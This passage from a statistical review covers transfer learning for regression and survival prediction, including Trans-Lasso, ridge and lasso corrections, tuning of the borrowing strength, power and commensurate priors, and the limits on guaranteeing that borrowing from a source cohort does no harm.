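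The simulations by Li and colleagues had 500 coefficients, 16 of them nonzero, 150 target observations and 20 sources of 100 observations each. For these numbers, and with every constant set to 1, the target-only lasso has an error of 0.66 and the formula gives:

| Total contrast h | Cost of the contrast | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 1.8 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
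| 3.6 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The gain disappears at a total contrast of about 3. Since the real constants are unknown, the table shows how the error grows but not the contrast at which the gain would disappear in practice.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. However, the correction does not by itself keep the error below s log p/n. An analyst can guarantee this bound only by returning to the target-only lasso when the contrast is large. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues point out, the corrected model can do worse than that lasso.

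### Many small differences

A ridge penalty on the differences suits a dense contrast, meaning one spread over most of the coefficients, better than the lasso does. With uncorrelated predictors, ridge multiplies every difference by the same factor between 0 and 1, so it keeps part of each one. The next table uses the same five coefficients and random errors as before, with each method's penalty set to the best value for that sample.

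| Method | One difference of 0.30 | Five differences of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| Target-only, no penalty | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Target-only ridge | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| Lasso correction | 0.003 | 0.037 |
| Ridge correction | 0.021 | 0.026 |

The lasso correction is by far the best method when one coefficient differs. When all five differ, its best threshold is almost zero, so it does no better than the unpenalised target-only model. The ridge correction does slightly better than target-only ridge in both cases.

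Bastani's simulations show the same pattern, with 100 coefficients, 1,000 source observations and 150 target observations. The corrected model performed nearly as well as one given the true contrast when few coefficients differed. When all of them differed, it was only slightly better than weighted pooling, and a sizeable gap remained between it and the model given the true contrast.

Li and colleagues doubt that exactly sparse contrasts are realistic, since most coefficients would have to be identical in both cohorts. Standardising the outcome separately in each cohort can also make a sparse contrast dense, because it rescales the coefficients by a different factor in each cohort. Their main result therefore limits the total size of the contrast rather than the number of coefficients that differ.

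Lyu, Guo and Liu (2026), in *Transfer Learning for Moderate–Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression*, developed a ridge correction for models with about as many coefficients as people, without assuming that the coefficients are sparse. In their theory and simulations, transfer goes from helping to harming as the source becomes less informative. To limit the harm, they mix the corrected model with a target-only ridge model and choose the proportions by cross-validation.

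The penalty can also vary between coefficients. He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Feature-wise and Sample-wise Adaptive Transfer Learning for High-dimensional Linear Regression*, estimate the target coefficients and the contrasts together, with a separate penalty weight for each contrast. Ideally the weight is zero where a coefficient really differs, so that shrinkage does not distort the correction. In the first five-coefficient example, this would leave the third coefficient at its target-only estimate of −0.14 and cut the total error from 0.012 to 0.002. In practice nobody knows which differences are real, so the method uses a penalty that levels off for large differences. It approaches the ideal only as the target data become sufficient to detect the real ones.

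For dense contrasts, He and colleagues give each source cohort a single weight. More weight on distant sources increases the effective sample size but also the bias. With the best weights, the method provably improves on using the target data alone. But the analyst has to choose the weights by cross-validation, and the proof doesn't cover the errors this introduces.

Zhao and colleagues instead weight each person in the source cohort by how well that person's outcome fits the target relation compared with the source relation. Suppose the source model predicts 2 for someone, the target model predicts 1, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The person gets a weight of 1.35 if the outcome is 1.2, and 0.37 if it is 2.5. With the correct weights, this method converges faster than the target-only lasso, however large the contrast is. But the weights depend on the target coefficients,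 which the analyst is trying to estimate, and Zhao and colleagues find that when the target cohort is small, the method performs worse with estimated weights than with the correct ones.

### When some of several sources mislead

An analyst with several sources rarely knows which ones are close to the target. The full Trans-Lasso method handles this by building several corrected models and combining them:

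1. Split the target cohort at random into two halves.
2. For each predictor, average the product of predictor and outcome in each source and in the first half of the target, and take the difference. With standardised, uncorrelated predictors, this estimates the difference in coefficients without fitting a regression.
3. For each source, keep only the largest of these differences, because the many small ones are mostly noise. Add up their squares and rank the sources by the total.
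4. Fit a corrected model with no source, one with the closest source, one with the closest two, and so on up to all of them, always using the first half of the target data.
5. Use the second half to choose a weight for each of these models. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The final model is the weighted average.

With 20 sources, the ranking leaves 21 models to combine, compared with more than a million for every possible subset. Li and colleagues prove that the combined model's error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most a term of order (log K)/n, where K is the number of sources. One candidate is a lasso fitted only to the target data, so misleading sources can add little to the combined model's error.

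That lasso is fitted to only half the target cohort, though, so its error is roughly twice that of a lasso fitted to the whole cohort. The theory leaves out factors of two, but they matter in a small cohort. Li and colleagues reduce this loss of accuracy in their simulations by swapping the two halves and averaging the results.

In those simulations, each good source differed from the target by 0.3 in 2, 6 or 12 randomly chosen coefficients, and each bad source in 50. Correcting a pool of all 20 sources did worse than the target-only lasso when few sources were good. The full method usually did almost as well as a version that was told which sources were good. The gap was larger when the good sources differed in 12 coefficients, because the ranking did not always separate them from the bad ones.

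These simulations are weaker evidence about the correction step than they seem. When all 20 sources are good, a difference of 0.3 in one source's coefficient shifts the pooled coefficient by only about 0.014, while the penalty sets the correction's threshold at 0.29. The correction can hardly ever remove such differences, so most of the gain must come from averaging over sources whose individual differences cancel out. A clinic with a single source cohort would not benefit from this averaging.

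### Predicting gene expression

Li and colleagues tested Trans-Lasso on the Genotype-Tissue Expression (GTEx) data, which record how active each gene is in 49 tissues from 838 donors. They predicted the activity of one gene, JAM2, from that of 1,079 others. They used each brain tissue in turn as the target, with 126 to 237 samples, and the other tissues supplied about 14,800 samples on average.

Trans-Lasso had the lowest error in every target tissue, on average 17% below the target-only lasso's. A correction applied to a pool of all tissues did worse than the target-only lasso in some tissues, such as the frontal cortex, so the aggregation step was useful. Neither method helped much in the pituitary gland, probably because JAM2 behaves differently there. For 25 other genes on the same chromosome, Trans-Lasso again did best overall, and correcting the full pool was usually about as accurate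 as the target-only lasso.

Two features of this comparison may make borrowing look more effective than it is. The only target-only model was a lasso, which does poorly if many genes each have a small effect. Li and colleagues also held out a fifth of the target samples for testing, but because donors overlap between tissues, the source data could still contain other tissues from the same people. A clinic borrowing data from another hospital's patients would not have this overlap.

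TransMission, a newer method, fits the cohorts jointly and penalises the differences between them. *High-dimensional Parameter Transfer With Fused-Regularizer* (2026) tested it on the same data with the roles reversed, using the brain tissues as sources and each of 36 other tissues as the target, with about 1,600 predictors. TransMission had the lowest error of the methods compared in 32 tissues and the second lowest in the other four.

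Gene expression data also contain outliers, which squared-error methods weight heavily. *A robust transfer learning approach for high-dimensional linear regression* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a weakness of existing transfer methods. It replaces the usual error distribution with a t-distribution, under which extreme values are less improbable and so have less influence on the fit.

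### Yes-or-no outcomes and survival times

For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst replaces the squared error in both steps with the negative log-likelihood of a logistic regression. The source model's log odds become an offset, a term whose coefficient stays fixed at 1, and the target data determine the correction to it:

$$\log\text{ odds}=x^\top\hat\beta_S+x^\top\delta$$

Bastani proves nearly the same error bound for this and other generalised linear models, including logistic and Poisson regression. Tian and Feng's screened method ends with a correction of this kind.

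Rare outcomes make the correction less sensitive. If a share π of n people have the outcome, the standard error of a coefficient is about 1/√(nπ(1 − π)) for a predictor with variance 1. In Bastani's diabetes cohort of 301 patients, 13% of whom had the outcome, the standard error is 0.17. The largest chance error among 100 coefficients is about three times that, or 0.52. A penalty strong enough to exclude nearly all chance differences would also exclude any real difference smaller than an odds ratio of about 1.7 per standard deviation. A weaker penalty would keep smaller real differences, but also more chance differences.

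A Cox model works in the same way, with the source risk score as the offset in the log event rate. CORE-Cox, which Yu and colleagues developed for UK Biobank, is one such method. A Cox model also has a baseline hazard, the event rate over time for someone whose risk score is zero. The analyst can estimate it from the target data alone or borrow it from the source too. In *Prediction-Oriented Transfer Learning for Survival Analysis*, Gu, Zeng and Lin (2026) describe two existing methods that penalise differences in both the coefficients and the baseline hazard. They criticise these methods for assuming that baseline hazards are similar, that a Cox model is correct in every cohort, and that all cohorts have the same predictors.

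Their alternative penalises differences in predicted survival. Let Šᵢ be the source model's probability that person i survives to a given time, and Sᵢ the target model's. The method maximises the target log-likelihood per person plus ξ times the average of

$$\check S_i\log S_i+(1-\check S_i)\log(1-S_i)$$

which is highest when the two probabilities agree. The tuning parameter ξ sets the strength of the pull. The source model can be of any type and can use fewer predictors than the target model. Gu and colleagues prove that their estimate converges faster than a target-only one when the source predictions are accurate enough.

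This method still needs the two cohorts to have similar baseline risks. Suppose their coefficients are the same, but the event rate is twice as high in the target. When the source model predicts an 80% chance of survival, the true chance in the target is 64%, and the penalty pulls the prediction toward 80%. A method that corrected only the coefficients and estimated a separate baseline hazard for the target would need no correction here, because the coefficients already match.

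### Differences outside the allowed corrections

Every correction can change the source model only in certain ways. A linear one can change the slope for age, for example, but cannot add a curve or an interaction between age and blood pressure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Transfer Learning for Survival Prediction and Treatment Inference*, work out what this implies for the Cox model. They use the source risk score f̂ as an offset and add a small set of correction terms z, chosen in advance and fitted without a penalty. If f₀ is the true source risk, the error of the source model splits into three parts:

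$$\hat f-f_0=c+b^\top z+e$$

The target's own baseline hazard absorbs the constant c, and an unpenalised correction absorbs bᵀz completely, however large it is. For example, if age is one of the correction terms and the source model overstates the effect of age, the fitted survival curves are exactly the same as if the source model had been right about it. This is no longer true when the correction is penalised.

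The remaining error e passes into the predictions, as does any real difference between the cohorts that the correction terms cannot express. Wang and colleagues simulate one such difference, sin(πx₂) + 0.8x₁x₄, with independent predictors distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. Its variance is 0.57. The best linear correction removes about 0.30 of this and leaves 0.27, no matter how many people are in either cohort. In another of their simulations, with 300 target patients, a target-only model had a total error of 0.25 on the same scale.

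This kind of leftover error can also distort an estimated treatment effect in a randomised trial. In a simulation with 3,000 target patients and a true hazard ratio of 0.7, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 88.6% of the time.

More flexible correction terms would capture more of the difference between the cohorts but need more target data. Wang and colleagues therefore used the target data to choose among a few sets of terms. They also compared their unpenalised corrections with a lasso correction modelled on TransCox, one of the methods that Gu and colleagues criticise, but their version did not borrow the baseline hazard. When the true difference was linear, the source had at least 1,000 patients and both methods started from a spline model of the source, the unpenalised correction was more accurate. With only 300 source patients, the lasso correction was better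 because it could repair some errors in a poorly estimated source model.

The main application used data from 143 lung cancer patients in the POPLAR trial, 100 of whom died, to help predict survival in a later trial, OAK. The table shows each model's integrated Brier score when 100 OAK patients were available for training. The score is the average squared difference between predicted survival and what happened, so lower is better.

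| Model | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|
| Target-only Cox | 0.2213 |
| Target-only ridge Cox | 0.2126 |
| Lasso correction to a Cox model of POPLAR | 0.2139 |
| Lasso correction to a ridge Cox model of POPLAR | 0.2084 |
| Unpenalised correction to a neural network trained on POPLAR | 0.2035 |

The lasso correction to the unpenalised POPLAR model beat the unpenalised target-only model but did slightly worse than target-only ridge, so by the stricter comparison it was negative transfer. Adding a ridge penalty to the source model turned this into a gain. With only 100 deaths in the source, the unpenalised coefficients were probably too noisy for the correction to repair. A linear approximation of the neural network's risk score did just as well (0.2036), so the network's advantage did not come from its flexibility. With 400 or more training patients, the network and the lasso corrections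 differed by less than 0.002.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues used a Dutch breast cancer cohort as the source to help predict outcomes in a German one. With 100 training patients, the lasso correction scored 0.1713 and the unpenalised correction 0.1728, compared with 0.1816 for a target-only Cox model (lower is better).

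## How is the strength of the pull toward the source chosen?

Analysts choose the strength of the pull either by estimating how much the cohorts differ or by trying several penalties and keeping the one that best predicts outcomes for held-out members of the target cohort. Both methods depend on the small target cohort, so the chosen strength is uncertain. A rule that favours a stronger pull gains more from the source when the cohorts are alike but does more harm when they differ.

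### One fit to both cohorts

Chen and colleagues, whose work for Google supplied the one-average example, fit the two regressions together. Their method, data-enriched regression, finds target coefficients β_T and source coefficients β_S that minimise

$$\lVert y_T-X_T\beta_T\rVert_2^2+\lVert y_S-X_S\beta_S\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert X_T(\beta_S-\beta_T)\rVert_2^2$$

When λ = 0, the source and target models are fitted separately, and β_T is the unpenalised target-only model. An infinite λ forces the two models' coefficients to be equal, which is pooling. In Bastani's two-step correction, an infinite penalty gives direct transfer instead. Because the penalty applies to the difference between the two models' predictions for target people, changing a predictor's units does not affect it.

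The solution is an average of the two separate least-squares fits, b_T and b_S, with a matrix W as the weight:

$$\hat\beta_T=Wb_T+(I-W)b_S,\qquad W=(V_S+\lambda V_T+\lambda V_S)^{-1}(V_S+\lambda V_T)$$

Here V_T is the matrix of sums of squares and products of the predictors in the target cohort, and V_S is the same for the source. If the predictors are uncorrelated in both cohorts, each target coefficient gets its own weight:

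$$w_j=\frac{1+\lambda\nu_j}{1+\lambda+\lambda\nu_j}$$

where νⱼ is predictor j's sum of squares in the target divided by that in the source. Take 100 target people, 10,000 source people and λ = 4. A predictor with the same variance in both cohorts has ν = 0.01, and its target estimate gets a weight of 21%. If the predictor's variance in the source is only a hundredth of that in the target, ν is 1 and the weight rises to 56%, because the source data contain less information about that coefficient.

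The sum of these weights is the fit's degrees of freedom, which measures how closely the predictions for target people follow those same people's outcomes. It equals the number of coefficients, p, when λ = 0. When λ is infinite and the predictors have the same distribution in both cohorts, it is pn/(n + N). With ten coefficients, 100 target people and 900 source people, it falls from 10 to 1.

### Plug-in, corrected AIC and cross-validation

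The plug-in method writes the expected error as a function of λ, replaces the unknown quantities with estimates, and picks the λ that minimises the result. For one average, it puts the observed difference D into the formula for the best weight on the target average:

$$\hat w=\frac{D^2+s^2/N}{D^2+s^2/N+s^2/n}$$

This rule is cautious because random error makes D² larger on average than the true d². A bias-adjusted version first subtracts the expected excess, s²/n + s²/N, from D² and replaces a negative result with zero.

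Corrected AIC (AICc) scores each penalty by its fit to the target data plus a charge for degrees of freedom (df):

$$n\log\hat\sigma^2(\lambda)+n\,\frac{1+\text{df}/n}{1-(\text{df}+2)/n}$$

where σ̂²(λ) is proportional to the sum of squared residuals in the target cohort. In the example with ten coefficients, AICc prefers the target-only model to pooling only if its sum of squared residuals is at least 19% lower. Overfitting alone would make it about 9% lower if the cohorts were identical.

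In cross-validation, the analyst holds out only target people, because accuracy in the source doesn't matter, and every fit uses the whole source cohort. For one average and K folds, Chen and colleagues show that the chosen weight centres on

$$\frac{D^2-s^2/(n-1)}{D^2+s^2/[(n-1)(K-1)]}$$

With fewer folds, the denominator is larger, so the target average gets less weight. The smaller target training sets make the source look more useful, as in nested cross-validation. Cross-validation also gives the source more weight because it treats the source average as fixed, ignoring its random error.

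The table gives the weight each rule puts on the target average for n = 100, N = 10,000 and s = 1. Every weight is at least 0.01, the weight that pooling would give.

| Observed difference | Plug-in | Bias-adjusted plug-in | Leave-one-out | 10-fold | 5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
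| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The rules disagree most when the observed difference is about one standard error. With an extremely large source and a known variance, the more cautious plug-in rule has 0.47 times the target-only error when the two means are equal and about 1.25 times that error at its worst. The corresponding figures for the bias-adjusted rule are 0.33 and about 1.5.

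### What the simulations found

Chen and colleagues simulated estimating a single average and compared methods that use the data to decide how much to borrow. The test-then-pool rule had the highest worst-case error, followed in descending order by 5-fold cross-validation, 10-fold cross-validation, AICc and leave-one-out cross-validation (the last two almost tied), and the plain plug-in rule. The order roughly reversed when the source and target means were close.

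An absolute-value penalty moves the target average a fixed distance toward the source average, stopping at the pooled average if it gets there. With both penalties tuned as well as possible, it did worse than the squared penalty.

Their regression simulations had 1,000 target and 10,000 source observations, with the predictors' covariances drawn at random and separately for the two cohorts. When the coefficients were the same in both cohorts, the errors relative to the ideal penalty were:

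| Method | 2 coefficients | 10 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pooling | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| AICc | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Bias-adjusted plug-in | 1.76 | 1.19 |
| Plug-in | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| One weight for all coefficients | 1.91 | 2.43 |
| Target-only | 4.13 | 3.18 |

With ten coefficients, AICc captured almost all of the available benefit. Ten observed differences give a better estimate of how far apart the cohorts are than two do, so the estimated penalty is closer to the ideal one. Using a single weight for all ten coefficients worked poorly, probably because it couldn't adjust to the differences between the cohorts' predictors.

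As the difference between the cohorts' coefficients grew, pooling went from nearly ideal to worst, and its error grew without limit. The tuned methods' errors rose toward the target-only error, but with five or more coefficients they stayed below it at every difference simulated. Among the tuned methods, those that borrowed more aggressively looked better overall, because they gained a lot when the cohorts were alike and differed little from the others when the cohorts were far apart.

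A small clinical cohort may benefit less than the simulated target cohort, which had at least 100 people per coefficient, enough to estimate a penalty well. The target-only model used for comparison was also unpenalised. The true target coefficients were all zero, so a ridge penalty would have removed nearly all of that model's error.

### Tuning survival models

Survival methods often use cross-validation on the target cohort to set the strength of the pull. *Source projection for calibrated transfer learning in survival prediction* (2026) compares several of these methods and tunes their penalties by five-fold cross-validation. For CoxTL, a transfer method for the Cox model, it tries penalties from 0.001 to 10. For the method of Gu and colleagues, which pulls predicted survival toward the source model's predictions, it tries zero and powers of two from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2¹⁵. Including zero lets the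 analyst recover the target-only fit exactly. If the largest penalty in the grid is too small, it can prevent strong borrowing between nearly identical cohorts.

A smaller standard error is not a good reason to choose a stronger penalty. *Information Borrowing for Cox Regression with an Auxiliary Outcome* (2026) gives an example from ACTG 175, an HIV trial, where the borrowing is from a second outcome rather than a second cohort. With no penalty, the estimated log hazard ratio for treatment was −0.689, with a standard error of 0.096. At λ = 0.3, these changed to −0.667 and 0.092. This reduced the variance by 8%, but a bias of 0.027 would cancel that gain, and the estimate had already moved by 0.022. Under the paper's prespecified rule, no penalty should be used, because the predictors' effects on the two outcomes were not close enough.

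### The penalty as a prior

A squared penalty on the contrast is equivalent to a Bayesian prior. In the regression of van Wieringen and Binder (2020), in *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets*, the analyst minimises

$$\lVert y_T-X_T\beta\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\beta-\hat\beta_S\rVert_2^2$$

This is equivalent to the ridge correction, which fits a ridge regression to the source model's errors in the target cohort. It also gives the posterior mean (each coefficient's expected value given the data) if each coefficient has a normal prior centred on its source estimate with variance σ²/λ. An analyst who expects coefficients to differ between the cohorts by about τ should therefore set λ to σ²/τ².

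With uncorrelated predictors of variance 1, λ acts like a count of extra target people, and the target estimate gets a weight of n/(n + λ). If σ is 1 and the typical difference is 0.2, λ should be 25. In the one-average example, a source cohort at d = 0.2 was also equivalent to at most 25 target people.

Van Wieringen and Binder choose λ by cross-validation but set a lower limit on it, so that the updated model still fits the earlier data. This suits their problem, in which batches of data arrive one after another and share the same true coefficients. If the target cohort's coefficients differed from the source's, the analyst would have to borrow from the source even when doing so causes harm.

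The prior's variance can also come from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates*, use it for treatment effects in subgroups. A randomised trial gives unbiased but noisy estimates, and a larger observational study gives more precise but possibly biased ones. They assume that the biases are draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance γ². The simplest estimate of γ² is the average squared difference between the two sets of estimates minus the part due to random error. For subgroup k, the weight on the trial is

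$$\frac{\hat\gamma^2+o_k^2}{\hat\gamma^2+o_k^2+t_k^2}$$

where oₖ² and tₖ² are the variances of the observational and trial estimates. This is the best-weight formula with γ̂² in place of d². A second step shrinks the weighted estimates toward zero.

They tested the method on the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy in a trial of 16,608 women and an observational study of 53,054. They drew small samples from the trial and measured how well each method recovered the effects on heart disease found in the full trial. The errors for 30 subgroups, relative to using the trial sample alone, were:

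| Method | 1,000 trial women | 8,000 trial women |
|---|---|---|
| Observational study alone | 51% | 157% |
| Weights based on variances only | 46% | 67% |
| Estimated bias plus shrinkage toward zero | 19–20% | 38–41% |

Ignoring the bias was riskier when the women were split into six subgroups. With 8,000 women in the trial, weights based only on variances gave 102% of the trial-only error, compared with 60% to 72% for the new method, depending on how the variances were estimated (four ways were tested). However, Rosenman and colleagues did not test shrinking the trial estimates toward zero without using observational data, so some of the improvement may not come from borrowing.

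### Priors that discount the source

Another approach is to give every source person less than full weight. The power prior raises the source likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1, so that N source people count as about aN. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the best power for a model with p coefficients. If D̄ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per source person, a measure of how much the two cohorts' outcome distributions differ, the best number of people to borrow, E = aN, satisfies

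$$\frac1E=\frac1N+\frac{2\bar D}{p}$$

For a single normal mean, 2D̄ equals d²/s², so the formula gives the same ceiling as before. When d = 0.2 and the source cohort has 10,000 people, E is about 25 and the best power is 0.0025.

Reznik also checked the formula for a yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 30% in the source and 50% in the target. The score was the extra log-loss over 4,096 target observations, compared with using the true probability. With 50 source people, the extra loss was 6.3 at full weight and 3.3 at the best power. With 1,000, it was 67 at full weight and 3.2 at the best power, which gave them the combined weight of about five people.

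Using the whole source at reduced weight also works better than using part of it at full weight. In the one-average example with n = 100 and d = 0.2, adding the best number of source people at full weight, about 15, cuts the error by 6%. Using all 10,000 at reduced weight cuts it by 20%, because their average is far less noisy than the average of 15 people.

In practice D̄ is unknown, and a rough guess is safe only if it errs toward borrowing less. Reznik argues that an estimate of the right order of magnitude is enough, because the loss changes little near the best power. By his formula, however, choosing c times the best power adds (c − 1 − log c)/2 to the loss for each coefficient. The added loss is only 0.15 at twice the best power and 0.7 at a tenth of it, but 3.3 at ten times it, which is about as much as the whole excess loss in the example.

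Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review priors that learn the discount from the data:

- The normalised power prior treats the power as unknown and estimates it together with the coefficients.
- The robust mixture prior combines a prior based on the source with a vague one. If each starts with a weight of 50% and the target data are four times as probable under the source prior, its weight rises to 80%.
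- The commensurate prior gives each coefficient its own strength of pull. In the software the review uses, a coefficient's difference from the source has a prior standard deviation of about 0.07 if the cohorts seem to agree on it, and usually more than 0.58 if they don't.
- The latent exchangeability prior sorts source people into those who follow the target's model and those who don't, and borrows only from the first group.

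Estimating the discount also has a drawback. Reznik cites proofs that the normalised power prior discounts the source even when the cohorts are identical, and that its estimated power goes to zero in large samples when they differ at all. He considers only the first a fault. When the cohorts differ, the best power also goes to zero as N grows, while the number of people borrowed, aN, levels off.

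### The total risk prior

Most two-step methods treat the source estimate as if it were known exactly, which is reasonable only for a large source. Wycoff, Arab and Singh (2026), in *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior*, instead estimate the coefficients of all cohorts together. Their prior puts the target coefficients close to those that would predict best across all the included sources combined:

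$$\Big(\sum_k\eta_kV_k+\tau I\Big)^{-1}\sum_k\eta_kV_k\beta_k$$

Here βₖ holds the coefficients of source k, Vₖ is its matrix of sums of squares and products, and τ is a ridge penalty. The indicator ηₖ is 1 if source k is included and 0 if not. The method samples many combinations of sources in proportion to their probability and averages the results, so the analyst does not have to choose a single list.

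If there is one source and its coefficients are large, the odds of including it in large samples are approximately

$$\left(\frac{\lVert\beta_T\rVert_1}{\lVert\beta_T-\beta_S\rVert_1}\right)^{p+1}$$

assuming even odds beforehand. The method therefore tends to include a source if the contrast is smaller than the target coefficients themselves, meaning that the source is a better centre for shrinkage than zero. This is a weaker requirement than beating the target-only model. With 399 coefficients the choice is also close to all-or-nothing, since a contrast just 1% smaller than the coefficients gives odds of more than 50 to 1.

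For a single average, the most probable value under this prior starts from the precision-weighted average of the two cohorts, whereas the Trans-Lasso starts from the source average. Wycoff and colleagues prove that their estimate has a lower expected squared error than the Trans-Lasso at every positive penalty, provided the source itself is not penalised, but show that this is not always true with several coefficients. The two estimates converge as the source grows, so the advantage is mainly for small sources.

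Their experiments used the GTEx gene-expression data, which covered 37 tissues with between 107 and 2,697 samples each. They predicted the activity of the gene JAM3 from that of 399 other genes. Each run used a random target tissue and 4, 8, 16 or 32 random source tissues, and they did 100 runs for each number of sources. The total risk prior had the lowest median error, by the widest margin when there were few sources. With few sources, the Trans-Lasso's median error was only slightly lower than that of an unpenalised regression on the pooled data, and its upper-quartile error was higher.

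One run of the method took about five hours on a graphics processor. A hospital with a single very large source cohort would gain little by using it instead of a penalised correction.

### Baseline risk and groups of predictors

A single penalty works badly if one coefficient differs between the cohorts much more than the rest, and the intercept is the most likely to do so. Suppose a linear model has ten coefficients, each with a squared standard error of 0.01 in the target cohort, and the source is extremely large. The intercepts differ by 0.5 and the nine slopes are identical. Using the target data alone gives a total expected squared error of 0.10 across the coefficients. With one penalty for all ten, the best penalty strength gives the target estimates a weight of 71% and lowers the error only to 0.071. Leaving the intercept unpenalised and taking the slopes from the source lowers it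 to 0.01.

In data-enriched regression, the analyst can free the intercept from the pull toward the source by setting its column to zero in the penalty term. This adds the random error of one extra coefficient. In a target cohort of 100 people with a true risk of 10%, the intercept of a logistic model has a standard error of about 0.33, so a typical error would change the estimated risk to 7% or 13%. Taking the intercept from a very large source is more accurate only if the true odds in the two cohorts differ by less than about 40%. With 1,000 people in the target cohort, the odds must differ by less than about 11%.

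In a Cox model, the baseline hazard acts as the intercept. Wang and colleagues leave it free and can also give the source risk score a free coefficient. This removes the error if all the source effects are too strong by the same factor, as in the simulation by Nieboer and colleagues with coefficients of 3 and 2. The remaining differences can then be penalised.

Leaving the baseline free can also remove most of the information available to borrow. *From priors to performance* used a melanoma trial of 262 patients to help analyse a later one of 426. It estimated the difference between treatment and control in the probability of surviving two years without a relapse. Without borrowing, the estimate's standard deviation was 0.047. A power prior with a = 0.5 reduced it to 0.041, equivalent to adding about 130 patients to the later trial, and the normalised power prior reduced it to 0.039, equivalent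 to adding about 190.

The commensurate prior left the standard deviation at 0.047. It borrowed only the predictors' coefficients, while the probability of relapse depended mostly on the baseline hazards, which the model estimated separately in each trial. The smaller standard deviations under the other priors do not prove that those priors were more accurate, because standard deviations do not measure bias. The estimated benefit of treatment rose from 5.3 to 8.0 percentage points under the normalised power prior, and the earlier trial had shown a stronger effect.

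The same reasoning supports separate penalties for groups of predictors. Age and sex may have similar effects in both cohorts, while laboratory values, which depend on local equipment and coding, may not. The best pull for each group depends on how much its coefficients typically differ between the cohorts, but a small group provides little information about that. The average of the squared differences for m coefficients has a relative standard deviation of about √(2/m), which is 32% for 20 coefficients and 100% for two. A small cohort is therefore likely to support only about two or three groups, chosen before looking at the outcomes.

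## Can any method guarantee that borrowing does no harm?

For a single quantity, such as one average or one coefficient, no method that borrows can guarantee an error at least as low as the target-only estimate's at every level of bias. For three or more coefficients together such a guarantee exists, but it covers only their total error, and the comparison is with an unpenalised target-only model. Papers on transfer use words like "safe" and "robust" for four different guarantees:

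- Dominance: the expected error is never higher than the target-only model's at any level of bias, and is lower at some.
- Bounded harm: the expected error never exceeds a fixed multiple of the target-only model's.
- Equal rate: as the target cohort grows, the error falls at least as fast as the target-only model's.
- Near-best selection: with high probability, the model chosen on held-out target people has an error close to that of the best candidate.

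### Why dominance is impossible for one quantity

Take the two averages again, with n target people, N source people, variance s² and a true difference of d. Let D be the observed difference, the source average minus the target average. With normal data, D is independent of the pooled average. The pooled average is too high by N/(n + N) times d, so an analyst who knew d could correct it exactly. In practice the analyst subtracts N/(n + N) times some estimate d̂, and the expected squared error is

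$$E=\frac{s^2}{n+N}+\left(\frac{N}{n+N}\right)^2\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat d-d)^2\big]$$

Pooling sets d̂ to zero. Setting d̂ to D gives the target average. To beat the target average at every value of d, a method would therefore have to estimate d more accurately than D does at every value.

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2023) points out that the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the quantity itself. The variance of D, the difference between the two cohorts' averages, is s²/n + s²/N, which is larger than the target average's variance, s²/n, even with millions of source people.

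No estimate of d beats D everywhere, and the proof is short. Measure everything in standard errors of D, so that D has an error of 1. Let b(d) be the bias of d̂ when the true difference is d, and b′ the rate at which that bias changes with d. By the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result on how precise an estimate can be, the variance of d̂ is at least (1 + b′)². An estimate that is never worse than D must then satisfy

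$$b^2+(1+b')^2\le 1,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad b'\le-\tfrac12 b^2$$

Suppose the bias is −0.2 at some point. To the right of that point it must keep falling by at least 0.02 per standard error, so it passes −1 within 40 standard errors. There b² alone exceeds 1, which contradicts the first inequality. A positive bias leads to the same contradiction on the left. The bias must therefore be zero everywhere, so b′ is also zero and the variance is at least 1. This means that no estimate can improve on D at one point without being worse than D at another.

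This argument covers methods whose estimate rises by one unit when every measurement rises by one unit. Pulling the estimate toward a fixed number, such as zero, makes it more accurate when the true value is near that number and less accurate otherwise.

A method can guarantee that borrowing does no harm if the analyst knows a limit on the bias, d. With n = 100, N = 10,000 and s = 1, suppose the analyst is sure that d is at most 0.2 in either direction. A fixed weight of 80% on the target average then gives at most about 80% of the target-only error. The same weight still helps up to about d = 0.3, but at d = 0.5 it raises the error by 64%, and the error keeps growing without bound as d increases. The guarantee therefore holds only if the limit is correct, and the limit has to come from outside the data.

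### Performance curves

Oberst and colleagues suggest judging a borrowing method by its performance curve, which plots the method's error, relative to the target-only error, against the true bias. Their reference method is the plug-in rule. The next table gives three curves for n = 100, N = 10,000 and s = 1. The lasso correction here uses a threshold of one standard error of D.

| True difference d | Plug-in rule | Lasso correction | Test-then-pool |
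|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.25 |
| 0.15 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.18 | 1.58 | 2.42 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.99 | 1.02 |
| 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.99 | 1.00 |

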